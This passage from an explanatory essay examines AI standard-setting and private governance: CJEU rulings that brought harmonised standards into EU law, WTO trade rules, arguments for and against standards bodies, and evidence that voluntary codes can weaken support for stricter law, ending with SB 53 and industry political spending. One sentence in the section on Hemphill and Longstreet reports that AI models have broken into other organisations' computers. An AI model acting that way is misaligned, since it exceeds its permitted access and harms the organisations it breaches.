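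The standard is too new to have a record of results like that of ISO 14001, whose benefits were modest and depended partly on government inspectors. Mueller and Yoo distinguish internal legitimacy, acceptance by a body's participants and the firms that may adopt its rules, from external legitimacy, acceptance by society. ISO's AI committee has more internal than external legitimacy. That is tolerable when the committee defines technical terms, but much less so when it decides how much risk outsiders should bear.

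### How two court cases drew standards into European law

The floors and ceilings of a new youth centre in Dublin cracked so badly that it became unusable. The builder, James Elliott Construction, spent €1.5 million on repairs and sued Irish Asphalt, which had supplied the crushed stone under the floors. The stone contained pyrite, a mineral that can swell when exposed to air and water. An Irish court found that the stone failed a European standard, partly because of its sulphur content, and ruled for the builder. On appeal, Ireland's Supreme Court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) whether it could interpret a standard written by CEN, a private body.

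In *James Elliott Construction Limited v Irish Asphalt Limited* (2016), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held that a harmonised standard "forms part of EU law" once the Commission has published a reference to it. The Commission had requested the standard and supervised the work, and products that met it could be sold throughout the EU. Manufacturers could prove compliance in other ways, but the Court held that this did not remove the standard's legal effects.

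The same judgment limited those effects. The law behind the standard covered market access, so it did not govern how or when an Irish court had to establish that the stone was defective. A product can therefore be lawful to sell across the EU and still breach the seller's contract. By the same reasoning, a company whose hiring software met a harmonised AI standard could still lose if a dissatisfied customer sued.

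*The EP's 'European Standards' Resolution in the wake of James Elliott Construction* (Van Cleynenbreugel and Demoulin, 2017) describes a "serious crisis of faith" after the James Elliott Construction ruling, because people had assumed that voluntary standards could never be EU law. In July 2017 the European Parliament called for more control over standards bodies. *Legal opinion on the European system of harmonised standards* (2024) reads the judgment more narrowly, as concerning only which questions the CJEU may answer for national courts.

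In the second case, two non-profit groups, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the Commission in 2018 for access to four harmonised standards that supported EU laws on toys and chemicals. The Commission refused because of the standards bodies' copyright, and a lower EU court agreed (Verfassungsblog, 2024). On 5 March 2024 the CJEU overturned the refusal, building on James Elliott. If harmonised standards are part of the law, people need to be able to find out what those standards require.

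*Copyright protection of Harmonized Standards not in question* (2024), from the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, emphasises that the Court did not dispute their copyright, though it found an overriding public interest in disclosure. Kanevskaia, in *Is it really all about the money?*, calls the decision a landmark. Money is part of the dispute, because standards bodies pay for some of their work by selling documents. If free access reduces those sales, the bodies may depend more on fees from the companies that already dominate the committees.

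A job applicant rejected by hiring software could use the ruling to read the standard that gives the software its presumption of conformity. But this right applies only once the standard is written, and neither case gave outsiders a seat on the committee that writes it. The rulings also cover only standards that the Commission has cited, so they do not entitle anyone to a free copy of ISO/IEC 42001.

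### Why trade law favours international standards

These standards can also constrain governments outside the EU. Under the World Trade Organization (WTO) agreement on technical barriers to trade, in force since 1995, countries must base mandatory product rules on relevant international standards, unless a standard would be ineffective or inappropriate for a legitimate aim such as safety. If a rule serves such an aim and follows the standard, the WTO presumes that it is not an unnecessary obstacle to trade, though a complaining country can try to show otherwise.

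Peru won a complaint against the EU over this duty in 2002. The EU allowed only one species, found mainly in European waters, to be sold as "sardines", while an international food standard also allowed names such as "Pacific sardines" for related species. Governments had written that standard, but the duty applies to ISO standards too. If Brazil required its own safety test for AI medical devices, an exporting country could argue that Brazil should have based it on an ISO test. The exporting country would have to show that the ISO test was good enough for Brazil's purpose.

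In 2012 WTO judges refused to treat a "dolphin-safe" tuna standard as international because countries needed an invitation to join the body that set it. ISO would easily pass that test, since it is open to a standards body from every country. Under trade law, which countries can take part therefore matters much more than whether they send company engineers or consumer advocates.

This pressure is weaker for frontier AI. The agreement covers goods, but a model that customers use over the internet is probably a service, for which WTO rules on standards are looser. The WTO's appeals body has also been unable to hear cases since December 2019, so a country that loses a dispute can often block the result by appealing.

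### A workable second best?

Mueller and Yoo accept many of the complaints about standards bodies but don't think they settle the matter. They borrow an argument from the economist Harold Demsetz, who warned against the "nirvana fallacy" of rejecting a real institution because it falls short of an ideal one. No body can be expert, democratic, fast and cheap at once, since consulting everyone takes time and the most knowledgeable people often have a stake in the outcome. The fair comparison is with actual governments, which struggle to hire AI specialists when companies offer some new PhDs as much as $800,000.

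They also see an advantage in competition. In the 1990s, Tim Berners-Lee and other web developers became frustrated with the slow Internet Engineering Task Force and founded the World Wide Web Consortium, which successfully standardised the web. Similarly, Wi-Fi beat Bluetooth for connecting devices to a local network because it was faster and had a longer range. If a government had picked Bluetooth, everyone might have been stuck with it.

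Unlike Wi-Fi users, who could notice the difference a standard made, an AI developer's customers cannot tell a strict safety test from a lax one. Mueller and Yoo concede that some standards, such as those against bias, impose costs on a firm without immediately benefiting it. To get firms to adopt these standards, they rely on fear of lawsuits, public anger and, above all, government regulation.

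Critics object that standards bodies make political choices that only look technical. Suppose hiring software recommends 30 per cent of male applicants and 24 per cent of female ones. The women's rate is 0.8 times the men's, which just satisfies a rule of thumb that American agencies adopted in 1978. The same software would fail if a standards committee set the minimum at 0.9. The legal scholars Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius warned in 2021 that much of the real rule-making under the EU's AI Act would happen in standards committees.

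Mueller and Yoo reply that rich companies also shape legislation, and that chip makers, cloud providers and model developers want different things, which makes it harder for one group to dominate. They suggest requiring consensus within each group of participants, so that companies could not win just by outnumbering civil society.

The point about legislation is fair, but a company's expert helps write the standard, whereas a lobbyist has no vote in a legislature. Divisions among companies also do little to protect outsiders. A chip maker and a developer may disagree over who pays for a safeguard, but both can save money by leaving it out. Consensus within each group would help more, provided someone paid for civil society's experts.

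Lawmakers could answer much of the critics' objection by setting the minimum ratio themselves and letting the committee work out how to measure it. This would be harder for catastrophic risks, because lawmakers would first need a measurement they could set a limit on.

In *How Private Governance Mitigates AI Risk*, Hemphill and Longstreet would trust companies further and let each industry define its own best practices. They wrote soon after ChatGPT appeared and thought no existing AI posed an existential threat. Models have since broken into other organisations' computers, so that assessment is a poor basis for policy now. Hemphill and Longstreet acknowledge that private rules lack effective enforcement and need well-designed incentives.

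### Do voluntary rules weaken support for law?

Mueller and Yoo rely on the threat of government regulation to keep private standard-setters honest, but private standards may weaken that threat. As Malhotra explains in a summary for Stanford GSB (2019), a company may do more than the law requires to persuade citizens, activists and politicians that they need not pursue a stricter law.

Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, used experiments to test how voters, environmental activists and government officials respond to companies' voluntary environmental programmes. The Audubon Society, an American bird conservation group, helped them study the activists. Fairly modest programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek much stricter government rules, and the effect was strongest when every company in the industry had joined.

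Activists and officials matter because they push for and write regulations, and one might have expected them to be harder to placate than the public. But the experiments were about pollution rather than AI, and they measured what people wanted after learning about a programme, not whether a legislature dropped a bill.

Dana and Nadler (2019), in *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, found that voluntary action can also increase public support for legislation. In two studies of practices such as sustainable forestry and cage-free eggs, a company's announcement that it was adopting the practice could have this effect, depending on people's political orientation. The two sets of results can be reconciled, because Dana and Nadler asked about laws that would make everyone do what the company had already chosen to do, while Malhotra and colleagues asked about laws that would go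 much further. A modest private rule may therefore increase support for a law that requires the same thing but reduce support for a stricter one.

A useful private rule can even leave people worse off. Suppose a law would prevent 80 of the 100 accidents expected next year and has a 60 per cent chance of passing in time. On average it prevents 48. A voluntary code would prevent 30 accidents if the law failed, but it also makes the law less likely to pass:

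| Chance of the law after the code | Calculation | Accidents prevented on average |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.5 × 80 + 0.5 × 30 | 55 |
| 36% | 0.36 × 80 + 0.64 × 30 | 48 |
| 20% | 0.2 × 80 + 0.8 × 30 | 40 |

The code does more harm than good if it lowers the law's chances below 36 per cent. It can also do harm by delaying the law. *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, a paper by Georgy Egorov and Bård Harstad, uses an economic model and finds that the possibility of self-regulation saves administrative costs but also leads to delays. A delay of a few years may be acceptable for a law on egg production, but it is more serious for AI, because the models the law was meant to cover could be obsolete by the time it passes.

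### When private rules became law

Private rules have also become public law. In 1915 the American Society of Mechanical Engineers published a code for building steam boilers, which had been exploding in factories and killing workers. States had begun to write conflicting rules, and manufacturers preferred a single standard. Most states eventually wrote the engineers' code into law.

Organic food followed a similar path. American farmers and private certifiers had developed their own definitions of "organic", which varied from place to place, and dishonest sellers could print the word on anything. Many organic farmers therefore wanted a legal definition. Congress ordered one in 1990, and the national rules took effect in 2002.

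In both cases, companies that already met a private standard stood to gain from making others meet it. The boiler code also specified things an inspector could check, such as the thickness of a steel plate, so lawmakers could adopt it almost unchanged. Lawmakers can copy much less from a promise to manage risks responsibly.

### Which way is AI going?

California's SB 53 turned voluntary safety frameworks into a legal duty, much as voluntary organic food standards became law. Anthropic endorsed the bill in September 2025. It had little to lose, because the law mostly required what the company already did, and it also applied to rivals that did less.

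OpenAI tried to replace state law with voluntary commitments. In March 2025 it proposed that the federal government shield developers from state AI laws if they worked with it voluntarily. That August it asked California's governor to treat developers as complying with state rules if they had signed the EU's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. OpenAI has a reasonable case, since fifty different sets of rules would be a burden. But a company can leave a voluntary agreement, and the state would then need another way to enforce the same duties.

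Developers and investors have also spent heavily on elections. Leading the Future, a political fund launched in August 2025, supports candidates who prefer one light national framework to varying state laws. It started with more than $100 million from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports candidates who favour stronger safeguards. This division within the industry should make it harder to persuade lawmakers that voluntary rules are enough. Malhotra and colleagues found the strongest effect when a whole industry joined, and the White House accord, with six signatories, comes closer to that than most AI schemes.

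Private rules have not so far prevented every stricter law. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill, and Illinois later made audits compulsory. Amodei, whose company signed the accord, has since called for federal legislation that goes well beyond it.

The greatest risk of displacement may come from a federal law that copies a private rule. If Congress enacted the accord's four steps, they would become a legal minimum, and states could add stricter duties unless the law barred them from doing so. If it did, Illinois could lose its compulsory audits before the first one takes place in 2028.
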